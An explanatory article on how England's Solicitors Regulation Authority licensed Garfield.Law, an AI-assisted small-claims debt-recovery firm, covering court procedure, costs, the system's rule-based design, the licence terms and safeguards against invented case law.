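# The Solicitors Regulation Authority's authorisation of Garfield AI, and the trial win that followed

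## How law firms are licensed and small debts are claimed in England and Wales

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorises and disciplines solicitors and most law firms in England and Wales. On 14 March 2025 it licensed Garfield.Law Limited, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims process, to provide legal services through artificial intelligence. The SRA announced the decision on 6 May 2025 and described the company as the first purely AI-based firm it had authorised. One of the firm's clients won a claim for £7,000 after a hearing on 14 May 2026.

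### Reserved work and the licence

Most legal work in England and Wales needs no licence. Section 12 of the Legal Services Act 2007 lists six activities that only people or firms authorised by a regulator, or exempted by the Act, may carry out: speaking for a party in court (a "right of audience"), conducting litigation, preparing land transfers and certain other formal documents, probate, notarial work and administering oaths. Legal advice is not on the list. Anyone may tell a shopkeeper that a customer has broken a contract, or write to the customer demanding payment, and may charge for it.

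The reserved legal activity relevant to debt recovery is the conduct of litigation. *Reserved legal activities*, a guide from the Legal Services Board, which oversees the legal regulators, defines it as issuing, pursuing or defending court proceedings and performing the ancillary steps. A party to the case does not need authorisation, so a builder whose customer has not paid can issue a claim and take it to judgment without a lawyer, as a "litigant in person". Anyone else who took those steps for the builder without authorisation would commit a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

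This boundary is hard to justify on the basis of risk. Nelson (2026), in *Litigating in today's world*, revives a 2017 complaint by Stephen Mayson, a scholar of legal regulation, that the six activities are "historical anachronisms", left over from old political bargains rather than chosen according to where clients most need protection. Nelson's main example is the conduct of litigation, whose scope the courts have argued over for twenty years, most recently in the Mazur case. The complaint has some force for AI. A chatbot that wrongly tells a creditor that a debt is too old to claim can do as much damage as one that botches a claim form, yet the law requires a licence only for the claim form.

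SRA authorisation lets a firm do reserved work and imposes obligations that also cover its other legal work. The firm and its solicitors must follow the SRA's codes of conduct, which require them to keep clients' affairs confidential, turn down work where clients' interests conflict and never mislead a court. The firm must carry insurance against its own mistakes, and in 2025 a limited company needed cover of at least £3 million for any one claim. A dissatisfied client can complain for free to the Legal Ombudsman, which can order a firm to pay up to £50,000. Businesses can use the service only if they are very small, broadly those with fewer than ten staff, so a medium-sized company has to negotiate or sue. The SRA can investigate, fine or close a firm, and the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal can strike a solicitor off the roll. Customers who buy debt-recovery letters from an unlicensed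 software company have only the protections in their contract and the general law.

The SRA authorises traditional solicitors' practices and separately licenses "alternative business structures", according to LexisNexis' *Authorisation & approval*. An alternative business structure, also called a licensed body, may have owners or managers who are not lawyers, so a programmer can hold half the shares and sit on the board. The SRA vets those owners and managers before it approves them.

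A licensed body must also appoint two officers who answer to the SRA. The head of legal practice, or compliance officer for legal practice (COLP), must be a lawyer, take all reasonable steps to ensure that the firm follows the terms of its licence and the professional rules, and report failures to the SRA. The head of finance and administration, or compliance officer for finance and administration (COFA), has the equivalent job for the accounts rules, which chiefly protect clients' money. Traditional firms have compliance officers too. The SRA can fine a licensed body up to £250 million, compared with £25,000 for most breaches by a traditional firm.

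All of these duties fall on people and companies. The SRA has no procedure for licensing software, and a firm is responsible for any bad document its system drafts.

### From reminder to hearing

A creditor usually responds to an unpaid invoice by sending a reminder, which has no set legal form. If the debtor is another business, the creditor can add interest at 8% above the Bank of England's base rate, plus fixed compensation (£70 on a debt of £7,000). The creditor then sends a letter before action, a formal demand that states the debt, the reason for it and a deadline, and warns that the creditor will sue if the deadline is missed. The courts' general guidance suggests allowing 14 days for a reply in a simple case. If a business is claiming from an individual, including a sole trader, a separate protocol gives the debtor 30 days and requires the creditor to enclose an information sheet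 and a reply form. A creditor who skips this stage can still sue, but risks a delay or a costs penalty.

The creditor, now called the claimant, then fills in a claim form, pays a fee and sets out the "particulars of claim", a concise statement of the contract, the goods or work supplied, the sum outstanding and the interest. *Make a court claim for money*, the government's guide for the public, directs most people to an online form and reserves the paper form for less straightforward claims, such as those for an uncertain amount or against three or more defendants.

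The court sends the claim to the defendant, who ordinarily has 14 days to file a defence, or 28 if they acknowledge the claim. Many defendants never answer. The claimant can then ask for a default judgment, which the court enters without a hearing and without weighing the evidence. *Record number of claims lodged at the county court* (Rose, 2026) reports that 94% of the 368,000 county court judgments made between April and June 2026 were default judgments. That share may not be typical of ordinary trade debts, because the Ministry of Justice thinks claims over parking on private land drove much of the record caseload. In the same three months, the Law Gazette reported, defendants contested 82,000 claims, and 12,000 claims of all sizes went to trial.

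A claim takes longer if the defendant files a defence. Under Part 26 of the Civil Procedure Rules, published by the Ministry of Justice, a court officer then provisionally assigns the case to a track, a level of procedure suited to its size. The small claims track is the normal one for claims of up to £10,000, with lower limits for some personal injury and housing cases. Each side must complete a directions questionnaire, a form about practical matters such as witnesses and the choice of court, and has at least 14 days to return it. The parties cannot agree to extend the deadline. A party that misses it gets a further notice of seven days, and if it misses that deadline too, the court strikes out its claim or defence without further order. A business owner running the case in the evenings could easily miss these deadlines, and even software that only kept a calendar would help.

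The next step is mediation. The main text of the rules still makes it voluntary, but the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 51ZE small claims track automatic referral to mediation pilot scheme* makes it compulsory for most claims issued since 22 May 2024. The pilot runs until 6 April 2027. A court mediator telephones the two sides separately, in a free appointment of up to an hour. Any agreement they reach is binding. A party who misses the appointment without a good reason may have to pay the court costs even if they win, or may lose the case outright. Most mediations end without a settlement. HMCTS (2026), the agency that runs the courts, recorded 10,001 small claims mediations in July 2026, of which 26.6% settled, compared with 5,339 a year earlier, of which 29.7% settled.

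The remaining cases go to a hearing. The court issues directions, which are a timetable of what the parties must do. The standard directions, set out in the Ministry of Justice's *Part 27*, require each side to file every document it relies on, and send copies to the other side, at least 14 days before the hearing. Judges commonly ask for signed witness statements among those documents, and for the whole set to be put in order as a bundle, with page numbers and an index. The claimant must also pay a hearing fee on time, or the court strikes out the claim.

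Hearings on this track are informal. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Practice Direction 27A*, a district judge generally conducts them. The strict rules of evidence do not apply, and the judge need not put witnesses on oath. The judge may limit cross-examination but must give reasons for the decision. The parties can speak for themselves, pay a lawyer, or bring someone else to speak for them, though this sometimes requires the judge's permission. A claimant who misses the hearing without giving seven days' written notice can lose the claim for that reason alone.

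A creditor who wins gets a court order telling the debtor to pay. If the debtor ignores it, the creditor has to apply, and pay again, for bailiffs, deductions from wages, a freeze on the debtor's bank account or a charge on the debtor's property. County court bailiffs collect debts of up to £5,000, so a creditor who wants bailiffs to enforce a £7,000 judgment would normally go to the High Court.

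### Why creditors give up

When the government announced new measures against late payment in July 2025, it said the problem cost the British economy £11 billion a year and closed 38 businesses a day. Court statistics count only the creditors who sue, so they don't measure how many write the money off. The costs and delays of a claim may lead many to do so.

The rule on lawyers' fees is the main obstacle to recovering small debts. In larger English cases, the loser usually pays a good part of the winner's legal bill. On the small claims track, rule 27.14, as published by the Ministry of Justice, limits the winner to court fees, a small fixed sum for issuing the claim, travel, some lost earnings for attending the hearing and capped experts' fees. Beyond these costs, the loser pays for the winner's solicitor only if the loser has behaved unreasonably, and refusing a settlement offer does not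 by itself count as unreasonable. Advicenow, a legal information service for the public, says judges order this only "very occasionally". The rule has a good purpose, because it lets people bring or defend a small case without fear of the other side's legal bill, but it also means that a creditor who hires a solicitor has to pay the fees out of the debt.

Court fees are the smaller part of the expense. *Civil court fees (EX50)*, the courts' own guide, gives the amounts below. The Ministry of Justice's list of increases planned for July 2026, *Court and tribunal fees*, does not include these fees.

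| Debt, including interest | Fee to issue the claim | Hearing fee | Total | Share of the debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £400 | £50 | £59 | £109 | 27% |
| £1,200 | £80 | £123 | £203 | 17% |
| £2,500 | £115 | £181 | £296 | 12% |
| £7,000 | £455 | £346 | £801 | 11% |

A claimant who wins can add these fees to what the debtor owes, but usually not a solicitor's bill. The guideline rates that judges used in 2025 to assess legal costs outside London ranged from just under £200 an hour for a junior solicitor to just under £300 for one with more than eight years' experience. Ten hours is a modest estimate for a contested claim with a mediation, witness statements and a hearing. At those rates it would cost roughly £2,000 to £3,000 before VAT, or about 30% to 40% of a £7,000 debt. If the debt were £1,200, the bill would exceed it, and the creditor would be better off not claiming.

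Small claims are also slow to reach trial. According to Rose's account of the official figures, half of those that reached trial between April and June 2026 had taken more than 41 weeks, and the average was 48.5 weeks, about nine weeks longer than before the pandemic. HMCTS's monthly average for July 2026 was 47.4 weeks. A creditor who sues over a disputed invoice can therefore expect to wait most of a year for trial, having already paid the issue fee and with some risk that the debtor will be insolvent by the end.

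### Expert systems and language models

Much of this work is routine, and two kinds of software can do parts of it. An expert system follows rules written by people, such as offering the claimant a request for default judgment if the defendant has filed nothing by the deadline. The same input always gives the same output, and a lawyer can check each rule, but the system cannot handle a situation its designers did not foresee. A large language model (LLM), the technology behind ChatGPT, has learned patterns from large amounts of text and writes by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment. It can make sense of a rambling email exchange about an invoice and draft a fluent letter in reply, though the wording may differ each time.

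An LLM predicts likely text, which is often true but not guaranteed to be. False content that an LLM presents as fact is usually called a hallucination. In legal work, the notorious form is an invented court case with a plausible name and reference. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. When the SRA announced Garfield's authorisation, it called case law "a high-risk area" for this technology.

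## Building Garfield, 2022 to 2024: what the system does at each step

### The founders

Philip Young, the solicitor who started Garfield, had already left legal practice when he thought of it. He qualified in 1999, worked at Hill Dickinson and Baker McKenzie, and then co-founded Cooke, Young & Keidan, a London firm that handles large commercial disputes. He told the Law Gazette that he decided to retire in 2022. He was driving across the United States when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. He had programmed for fun since the 1980s, so he tried it. In *Philip Young of Garfield AI* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Geek in Review, he says the more capable GPT-4, released a few months later, made him want to build something.

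He already had in mind a problem faced by his brother-in-law Andy King, a self-employed plumber near Sheffield with customers who didn't pay. King, quoted in Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, said he usually wrote such debts off because the courts were too slow and expensive, and that many people knew this and used it to get free work. Young had helped him recover some of the money, and for King £2,000 or £3,000 was the price of a summer holiday.

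Young then found Daniel Long, whom the press usually calls a quantum physicist. Long had worked at biotech and fintech start-ups, and his research field was neuromorphic photonics, which uses light and superconducting circuits to build computers modelled on the brain. He gave up a PhD on the subject to work on Garfield. In Litigating AI's *Daniel Long*, an episode of the firm's own podcast, Long says he had already started the PhD, while Young remembers him as still deciding whether to do it.

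Young and Long began in a coffee shop with a flowchart Young had drawn of every path a small debt claim could take. Long found it baffling. His first program was one large block of "if this, then that" instructions, which soon became too tangled to maintain, so he rebuilt it as separate stages, each with its own list of permitted actions. Young wrote some of the early code himself. When they applied for a government grant, one assessor called the project revolutionary and another found nothing novel in it.

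Both assessors were partly right. Software that follows a legal flowchart is decades old, but using an LLM to turn an untidy invoice or an angry email into input for that flowchart was new.

### Rules in control of a language model

Garfield combines an expert system with several LLMs, and the expert system has overall control. This is the most important feature of the design. When the SRA announced the authorisation, Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* wrongly described the service as powered entirely by an LLM.

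According to Long, the expert system tracks where a claim stands, calculates the deadlines and offers the user only the steps that the court rules allow at that point. It produces documents in the required form and sends them. It also applies some of the law, such as the time limit for suing. The LLMs extract facts from the user's uploads, interpret the user's messages and draft some of the text.

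The £10,000 limit on small claims shows why this should reduce errors. An LLM asked whether a £10,400 claim is within the limit would almost always answer correctly, but it might occasionally give a wrong answer with a fluent explanation. In Garfield, an LLM only finds the amount on the invoice, and ordinary code compares it with the limit. Long says in *Garfield Law*, an August 2025 podcast from the American Arbitration Association, that the aim was to turn legal questions into data that a program can verify. An LLM in this arrangement cannot skip the letter before action or ask for judgment a week early.

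The arrangement does not protect against a misread document. Long gives the example of a company number on an invoice, which the system might record as the user's. If an LLM extracts the wrong date, the expert system will correctly apply the time limit to that date and give no warning. To catch such errors, the firm shows users at every stage what the system has extracted, and does nothing until they approve it. Users know the facts better than any lawyer, but the attraction of the service is that it takes a few minutes, and people in a hurry do not always read what they approve.

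The rules can also be wrong or incomplete. A mistake in the code affects every claim that reaches that step, whereas a solicitor who misremembers a deadline spoils one case. *UK’s SRA takes unprecedented approach in authorising AI-enabled law firms* (Thomas, 2026) quotes Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association working group on AI, on a related worry about another firm's rule-based system, that the facts of a case could trigger an exception nobody has written into the rules.

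Drafting is even harder to control. If an LLM writes that the customer "accepted the work" when the customer's email said only "thanks, will look at it", checking dates and amounts won't catch the exaggeration, so the user or a lawyer has to notice it.

The founders tried to find such failures before launch. Long says the team spent more time testing the product than building it. Besides conventional software tests, they had an LLM play a user, sometimes with a genuine small debt to claim and sometimes without, and checked whether the system classified the claim correctly. This let them run many scenarios at once. But an LLM probably gives more orderly answers than a builder typing on a phone, so the results may overstate how well the system performs.

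Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the system works. Young told Legal Futures that the firm could "track mathematically" the quality of its results, but he gave no error rate. In April 2026 he told Thomas that lawyers rarely needed to adjust what the system produced, though this is the firm's own account. He told the Law Gazette that the LLM was "enterprise grade", without naming it. In Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law*, he confirmed the hybrid design and treated almost everything else as a trade secret.

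Better LLMs would not necessarily make the expert system redundant. Long doubts he would ever want to give its work to an LLM, because the firm would avoid writing the rules once but then pay for a model to work them out again in every case.

### One invoice, from upload to hearing

Suppose a small building company has owed an electrician £2,500 for two months. She opens an account with Garfield and passes the firm's identity and money-laundering checks. She then uploads her invoice, or connects her accounting software so the system can fetch it, and adds the written contract if she has one.

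The system extracts the names, dates and amounts, calculates any interest and checks whether it can take the claim. It won't take the electrician's claim if the debt is over £10,000 or if the contract sends disputes to arbitration. It also checks limitation, the deadline for suing, which is normally six years for a simple contract and twelve for one made as a deed. The electrician has to correct any mistakes and supply what the documents leave out. For instance, a part payment by the customer can restart the six years, but the original invoice wouldn't show it.

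Because the debtor is a company, the system also looks it up at Companies House, the public register, to check whether it is insolvent. It then uses the company's latest accounts to assess whether she is likely to be paid. This is a cheap way to avoid suing a business that has already collapsed, but it can miss one that is about to. Private companies have nine months after their financial year ends to file accounts, so the figures may be well over a year old. If the debtor were a sole trader or a homeowner, there would be no company accounts to check.

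The electrician now chooses between a polite chaser and a formal letter before action. The system drafts the letter and she confirms the facts in it. She can have it sent by email or post, or download it and send it herself. She can use her own letterhead, Garfield's or a plain one with just her name and address. The firm advises against the plain version because it thinks the others make more of an impression on debtors. According to Legal Futures, the letter makes clear that Garfield is an AI service.

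Long says most users get no further than this because the letters settle the matter. Legal IT Insider's *Garfield Law shares “£7k in 5 minutes” debt recovery* (September 2025) describes the firm's favourite example, a transport consultancy that recovered about £7,000 after sending one letter before action, with less than five minutes' work. (This was a different debt from the £7,000 claim that went to trial in 2026.) A letter from any solicitor might have had the same effect, but Garfield made it cheap and quick enough to be worth sending.

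The building company might instead reply that the wiring was faulty. The system then reads the reply, asks the electrician for the information it needs to assess the complaint, and drafts a response. She has to say whether the customer complained at the time and whether she went back to fix anything. Although an LLM can't inspect the wiring, it can organise her answers and word them politely.

If the company still doesn't pay, she can tell the system to prepare a claim. It drafts the claim form and the particulars of claim. She checks and approves them, and pays the firm's charge and the court fee. The system sends the documents to the court through an application programming interface (API), which lets two computer systems exchange data directly, and the court can send information back the same way. The firm needs its licence for this step.

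If the company ignores the claim, the system helps the electrician apply for default judgment once the deadline has passed. If the company admits the debt but asks for time, she decides what terms she will accept and the system deals with the paperwork.

A case becomes much more demanding if the debtor defends it. Young told The Geek in Review that debtors defend only about 2% to 5% of claims. Judging by the county court figures for April to June 2026, that is probably too low, and closer to the proportion of claims that reach trial. The difference matters to a small business deciding whether to sue, because a defended claim means months of extra work even if it settles before the hearing.

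In a defended case, the electrician supplies her account of events, her messages and photographs, and the names of any witnesses. The system helps her answer the defence, guides her through the forms that assign the case to the small claims track, and prepares the documents for the other side. It can also draft witness statements, as it did in the case that went to trial in 2026. An LLM's fluency is a risk here because a witness statement is supposed to be the witness's own evidence, and a draft that tidies up an uncertain memory may change what the witness tells the court.

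The system also helps her prepare for the compulsory mediation, but she takes the mediator's call and decides whether to settle. Before the hearing, it assembles the bundle as a PDF and writes a skeleton argument, a short outline of her case for the judge. She also gets a note for people who have never been to court, which covers things like wearing a suit, arriving on time and addressing the judge.

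At launch, the service did not include representation in court, so the electrician would have to speak for herself or find someone to do it. Young planned to offer junior barristers, and the firm instructed one for the 2026 trial. The system also could not help her enforce a judgment, so if her debtor ignored the court's order, she would have to fill in the forms without help. Young told The Geek in Review in May 2025 that he expected to add enforcement later.

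Solicitors can use the same system for their own clients. They submit documents, receive drafts and send the letters under their own name, while Garfield files the claim with the court. Young expected some creditors to prefer this because they would want a human lawyer to oversee the work.

### What it costs

At launch the firm charged £2 for a polite chaser letter, £7.50 for a letter before action and £50 for a claim form and particulars of claim. Users pay for each step as they reach it. The firm charges no subscription and takes no share of the money recovered. If the electrician used all three services, she would pay £59.50 before VAT, plus the court's fee of £115. A junior solicitor outside London would charge about three times that £59.50 for a single hour.

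Once a claim is under way, the firm's income comes from the small fixed costs that court rules allow a winner to recover, according to Legal Futures. In Litigating AI's *Introducing Garfield AI*, Young says the firm sets its fee for each stage at or below the recoverable amount "wherever possible". A successful user should therefore get most of the fees back from a debtor who can pay.

This is realistic for an undefended claim but less so for a contested one, because the winner cannot normally recover the cost of work on witness statements or a bundle. The Lawyer Portal (2026) puts the firm's charges in the 2026 trial at around £400, on top of court fees and other outlays. The winner would usually have to pay most of a bill that size, though it would still be far less than a solicitor would charge for the same work.

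The prices had not risen by mid-2026. In June, *UK freelancer recovers unpaid fee with AI in landmark case* (O'Sullivan, 2026) gave prices of £2 for a chaser and around £50 for help with filing a claim. In July, the firm's listing in an online shop for accounting software, *Garfield* (Xero, 2026), still advertised the two letters at £2 and £7.50, excluding VAT, and described the fees as recoverable from the debtor if the user wins. That description is reasonable for the letters when one business is suing another, because the fixed compensation for late payment, £70 on the electrician's debt, would cover them several times over.

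At £200 an hour, the £7.50 price of a letter covers just over two minutes of a solicitor's time. The firm told the SRA that Young would check everything at first, which he could do while there were few users. To make money from letters at that price, the firm would have to check them very quickly or check far fewer of them.

### Support from senior judges

Young showed an advanced prototype to senior judges before he approached the SRA. He told The Geek in Review that he would have been wasting his time if they had hated the idea. He said they liked it, although judges cannot endorse a particular product. The SRA's process took eight months and ended in March 2025, so he probably spoke to the judges by the middle of 2024.

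Lord Justice Birss, then the deputy head of civil justice, was already interested in this kind of tool. Lewis Silkin's *The role of AI in the civil courts of England and Wales* (2024) reports that in a speech earlier that year he suggested AI could guide litigants in person through low-value claims, much as a lawyer would. He said either the government or outside organisations could provide it.

The best-known demonstration came later, while the SRA was considering the application. Garfield gave it on 29 November 2024 at Friends House in London, at the annual forum of the Civil Justice Council, an official advisory body on the civil courts. According to the Law Gazette, the audience included senior judges.

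Press reports differ on what Birss was praising. Law360 reported that he told the Council in November that Garfield.Law was "absolutely at the core of what we can do for access to justice". Legal Futures used the same quotation but applied it to AI technology "as demonstrated by Garfield". The Legal Futures version seems more likely, since it fits his earlier speech and the rule against endorsing products. The advance programme, the Civil Justice Council's *13th National Forum* (2024), lists neither Birss nor Garfield, so it cannot be used to confirm either version.

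On either version, Birss was supporting the idea after seeing a demonstration, which could not show how often the system makes mistakes in real claims. Judges also had a practical reason to welcome it, because people without lawyers often bring badly prepared cases that take up court time. In Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts*, Young recalls one senior judge's view that some large companies behave as they do because they know few people will sue, and that they might change their behaviour if suing became easy.

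## The application and the licence, 2024 to May 2025

With senior judges in favour of the idea, Young took his prototype to the SRA. By his account the approval process lasted eight months, so it began in about July 2024. Most of the detail comes from Young, because the SRA has described its inquiries only in outline.

### Eight months of questions

Young told The Geek in Review that the SRA first had to decide whether it could regulate the business. It authorises firms to carry on reserved legal activities, so it needed to know whether Garfield's work included one. Young, who had practised in professional discipline as a sideline, thought the firm would be conducting litigation. The Legal Services Act defines that term but leaves the courts to work out which "ancillary" steps it covers, though Young complained that Parliament had never defined it. Software that only helped creditors fill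 in their own forms might have fallen outside the definition. Garfield was going to start the claims for them, and the SRA agreed with Young that this was reserved work.

Cope, in *How the First AI Law Firm Got Regulated*, a podcast interview with Young, blames the eight months on law that had not caught up with the technology. The SRA's ordinary processing times may be another explanation. According to its *Apply for authorisation of a new firm*, updated in October 2026, the SRA aims to decide within 90 days but warns that a decision could take 180. This period starts only when the SRA has every form, document and answer it has asked for, and Young may have counted the time before that. Under its older rules, the SRA could also extend the period to nine months if an application needed more thought. Garfield used the wait to line up its first users.

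The SRA's innovation team, SRA Innovate, which answers questions from firms with unusual proposals, also "worked with" Garfield, according to the SRA's *Response to Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, a comment on government plans for supervised testing of AI. Some of the firms that approach the team receive waivers, which are temporary exemptions from a rule. The response describes a two-year waiver that the SRA granted in April 2025 to let solicitors employed by another company, Valla Limited, handle claims with the help of AI. It mentions no waiver for Garfield, and Young describes a search for ways to fit the firm within the existing rules, so the team probably helped him understand the rules rather than relaxing them.

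After deciding that it could license Garfield, the SRA had to decide whether to do so. Young told Legal Futures that the regulator looked at "the product, the people involved and the risks".

Legal IT Insider reported that Garfield had a core team of five and a wider team of 15, which included three other solicitors, who worked as occasional consultants, and a barrister. Young told the American Arbitration Association that the SRA examined the team very closely and felt that, if it was going to back anyone, it would back them. His 25 years as a litigator and his knowledge of the disciplinary rules must have helped.

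The SRA wanted to know how the product worked and whether it would help people who could not otherwise use the courts. The hardest questions about risk concerned the court. Solicitors owe duties to the court as well as to their clients, and the SRA asked whether handing work to software would affect those duties. According to Young, this led to a long discussion about who would be responsible for the system, and the answer was that he would be.

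Young also says the SRA told him that a product at the level of "a reasonably competent human" would be more than good enough. The standard is sensible, since solicitors also make mistakes and many of Garfield's users would otherwise have no lawyer. But it is hard to apply without error rates for both the system and solicitors doing the same work, and the SRA's announcement included neither.

### The tests for a new firm

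An SRA spokesperson told Thomas that LawFairy, an AI firm licensed in 2026, "was authorised in the same way we authorise any law firm". Garfield also had to meet the ordinary tests in the SRA Authorisation of Firms Rules.

The SRA's *How we make our decision to authorise a firm* explains the rules for authorisation. Under rule 2.2, the SRA must refuse an application unless it is satisfied that the firm's owners and managers are suitable and that the firm will comply with its requirements. Approval must also be compatible with the public interest and the objectives of the Legal Services Act. The SRA assesses the managers as a group, against the size and type of business they plan to run. Under rule 2.3, it can also consider anyone outside the firm who might influence them. Rule 9.4 requires a lawyer with at least three years' experience to supervise the work. The SRA becomes concerned if the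 applicants have already done reserved work without a licence, or if their answers suggest that they don't understand why a risk needs managing.

Some of the checks on Young may have been a formality. The SRA automatically treats a solicitor with a current practising certificate and no disciplinary problems as fit to manage a firm. It does the same for a compliance officer who is a lawyer and a manager of the firm, if the firm's turnover is no more than £600,000 and the person is not a compliance officer at another firm. Garfield was a start-up selling letters at £7.50, so its turnover was probably well below that limit.

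All these tests are about people and organisations. Even the SRA's October 2026 checklist for applicants, which covers insurance, the firm's structure and the individuals' work histories, has no entry for technology. The SRA therefore had to treat questions about Garfield's software as questions about whether the firm would follow the rules. If the system mixed up two clients' documents, for instance, the firm would breach its duty of confidentiality. This approach let the SRA license a new kind of firm without writing new rules, but left it to decide how much testing of the software was enough.

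The SRA can approve an application outright, approve it with conditions or refuse it. It rarely refuses, because it first considers whether conditions could deal with the problem. Rule 3.1 lets it impose a condition when it grants a licence or at any later time, if this is in the public interest. One of the grounds in rule 3.2 must also apply, such as a risk to clients or a need to monitor the firm. Under rule 3.3, a condition can require the firm to take certain steps, restrict what it does, or forbid it to do something without the SRA's approval.

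The SRA's guidance gives the example of a solicitor who wants to open a new firm while the SRA is investigating money missing from her old one. She gets her licence on condition that she reports to the SRA every quarter on the money she holds for clients. The SRA could have used the same power to make Garfield report its errors every quarter, or to bar it from claims over £10,000.

### Why the SRA approved it

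In its announcement, the SRA said AI could make legal services better, quicker and more affordable. It was satisfied that an AI service could meet its rules, and it cited the checks on Garfield's work, the firm's insurance and the solicitors who would answer for any mistakes. Paul Philip, its chief executive at the time, said that with so many people and small businesses struggling to get legal help, "we cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge" on innovations that could benefit the public. He accepted that the risks of an AI-driven firm were "novel" and promised to monitor this one closely.

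Philip's argument had a legal basis, because the objectives of the Legal Services Act include improving access to justice and promoting competition. It was also persuasive for the smallest debts, where a solicitor's bill could exceed the sum at stake. But the SRA gave no estimate of how many creditors Garfield would help, and no benefit to creditors could have made up for unsuitable owners or a firm likely to break the rules.

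Young gave the American Arbitration Association another reason. He said the SRA, senior judges and the government were worried that people were already using ChatGPT and similar products to run their court cases, and wanted regulated alternatives. This may be a better argument than Philip's. A creditor who cannot afford a solicitor may have to choose between Garfield and a general chatbot, and only Garfield has insurance and a solicitor answerable for its advice. Young also thought the SRA saw AI law firms as inevitable and wanted to start with a team it trusted.

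### March, not May

The SRA granted the licence on 14 March 2025, and it took effect the same day, according to the SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)*. The announcement came more than seven weeks later, on Tuesday 6 May. The Law Society of Scotland's *Authorising the algorithm* gives the same date, and Law360 reported the news that evening.

Young had planned to launch quietly over six months, so that some claims could get well into the court process before the firm attracted attention. But the Financial Times ran the story over the early May bank holiday weekend. Young said the newspaper had "somehow" found out, while the Law Gazette thought the SRA had given it the story.

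Since then, many people have confused the announcement with the authorisation. The SRA's own response to the government dates the authorisation to May 2025. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* gives June in the summary under its headline and May in the article. A host of The Geek in Review said April, "just a month ago", in an episode from May. The date matters for the firm's earliest users because Garfield could lawfully conduct litigation for them from mid-March.

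### What the licence allows

The register lists Garfield.Law Limited, of Tunbridge Wells, as a licensed body with licence number 8010904. Young is both head of legal practice and head of finance and administration. The rules in force in March 2025 allowed this, and it is understandable in such a small firm, but it means the person who must report the firm's failures to the SRA is also its chief executive and co-created its software. At launch he also checked all the output.

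The licence covers five of the six reserved activities, including rights of audience and probate as well as the conduct of litigation. Most of these are unrelated to unpaid invoices, but they are all the reserved activities open to an SRA-regulated firm, since the SRA's rules exclude only notarial work. The SRA appears to have granted the full set without tailoring it to Garfield. The software still cannot address a judge, because a firm may carry on a reserved activity only through a person entitled to do it. But the licence would not stop Garfield from hiring suitable solicitors and opening a probate department.

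The terms of the licence are just as general. Garfield must meet the general conditions for licensed bodies and any other obligation under the SRA's licensing rules or the law. It may also do some financial services work connected with its legal work. The SRA evidently copied these terms from a template, as they still contain the placeholder "[The Firm]" where Garfield's name should be. They do not mention AI, case law, clients' approval or the £10,000 limit.

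The reference to "Rule 8" in Garfield's entry is confusing because it is out of date. In the old SRA Handbook (SRA, 2018), Rule 8 contained the general conditions for every firm, such as following the rules, paying fees, having compliance officers and giving the SRA information. The SRA replaced the Handbook on 25 November 2019, more than five years before it licensed Garfield. In the current rules, the general conditions are in rules 6 to 12, and rule 8 deals only with compliance officers. The error makes little practical difference, because the licence separately binds Garfield to its current obligations. Under the old numbering, any extra conditions for a particular firm came under Rule 9, which Garfield's entry does not mention.

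### Conditions and safeguards

The Law Gazette reported that the SRA "made several conditions", including that the system must not propose case law and must get the client's approval for every step. In its announcement, the SRA described both as features of the system and did not use the word "conditions". According to its guidance, the SRA publishes details of any conditions it imposes on a firm, and Garfield's register entry shows only the general ones. The SRA probably wanted to see both features before it approved the firm, which would make them conditions in the everyday sense. It relied on them as safeguards but did not write them into the licence.

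The SRA adds special conditions to licences when it thinks they are necessary. Legal Futures' *SRA imposes conditions on PwC and Direct Line’s ABS licences* describes "a host of conditions" on the licences of the accountancy firm and the insurer. Both also received waivers from a rule meant to stop law firms offering mainstream legal services through a separate, unregulated business.

The difference would matter if Garfield dropped a safeguard, for example by letting an LLM suggest court cases. If a licence condition prohibited this, the firm would be in breach as soon as it made the change, even if every case was genuine, and Young, as head of legal practice, would have to report the breach to the SRA. Without such a condition, the change would not in itself be a breach. The SRA would have to show that the firm had broken a more general duty, such as the duty not to mislead the court, or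 that it no longer met the tests for a licence. This would be much easier after an invented case had reached a judge. Similarly, Garfield would not break its licence merely by taking on a claim for £12,000.

The SRA would still have strong powers, and would probably start by adding a condition under rule 3.1. Under rule 4.3, it could suspend or revoke the licence if the firm broke the SRA's rules or withheld information the SRA had reasonably requested, or if the public interest required it. It would normally have to give at least 28 days' notice. It could also act if it had granted the licence based on misleading or inaccurate information. This ground would cover a firm that described a safeguard it never meant to keep, but would be harder to use against one that kept the safeguard for a year and then dropped it.

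Leaving the safeguards out of the licence was practical because Young had always planned to check every document at first and only a sample later, and the SRA would have had to amend any condition that required full checking. But Garfield's clients and the people they sue cannot find the safeguards in the register. If the firm dropped one, the entry would stay the same, and the SRA would have to find out through its regular meetings with the firm or from a complaint.

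## The safeguards the regulator relied on

The ban on case law and the need for the client to approve every step limit what the software can do. The other safeguards the SRA relied on depend on people: lawyers check the work, a named solicitor is accountable for it, an insurer covers the firm and the SRA monitors it. Only the ban on case law is unique to an AI firm. Any solicitor needs a client's instructions before suing someone, and every firm must have insurance.

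### No case law

The ban is aimed at invented court cases. English judges follow earlier decisions of higher courts, so a fake decision could lead to a wrong result, and even a suspicious judge must spend time looking for it. In the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), which lawyers usually call Munir after one of the two cases in it, the judges described this search as "a fool's errand". One lawyer had cited a non-existent appeal called Horleston, and when the judges asked Google's AI about it, they got a different panel of real appeal judges each time they reworded the question.

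The leading English judgment on the problem is the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which came out a month after the SRA's announcement. A barrister acting for a man who wanted temporary housing had cited a nonexistent case, El Gendi, under a reference number that belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) counted five fictitious citations in her document. The judge who first dealt with the citations could not establish that AI was responsible, but he referred the lawyers to their regulators and made them pay wasted costs.

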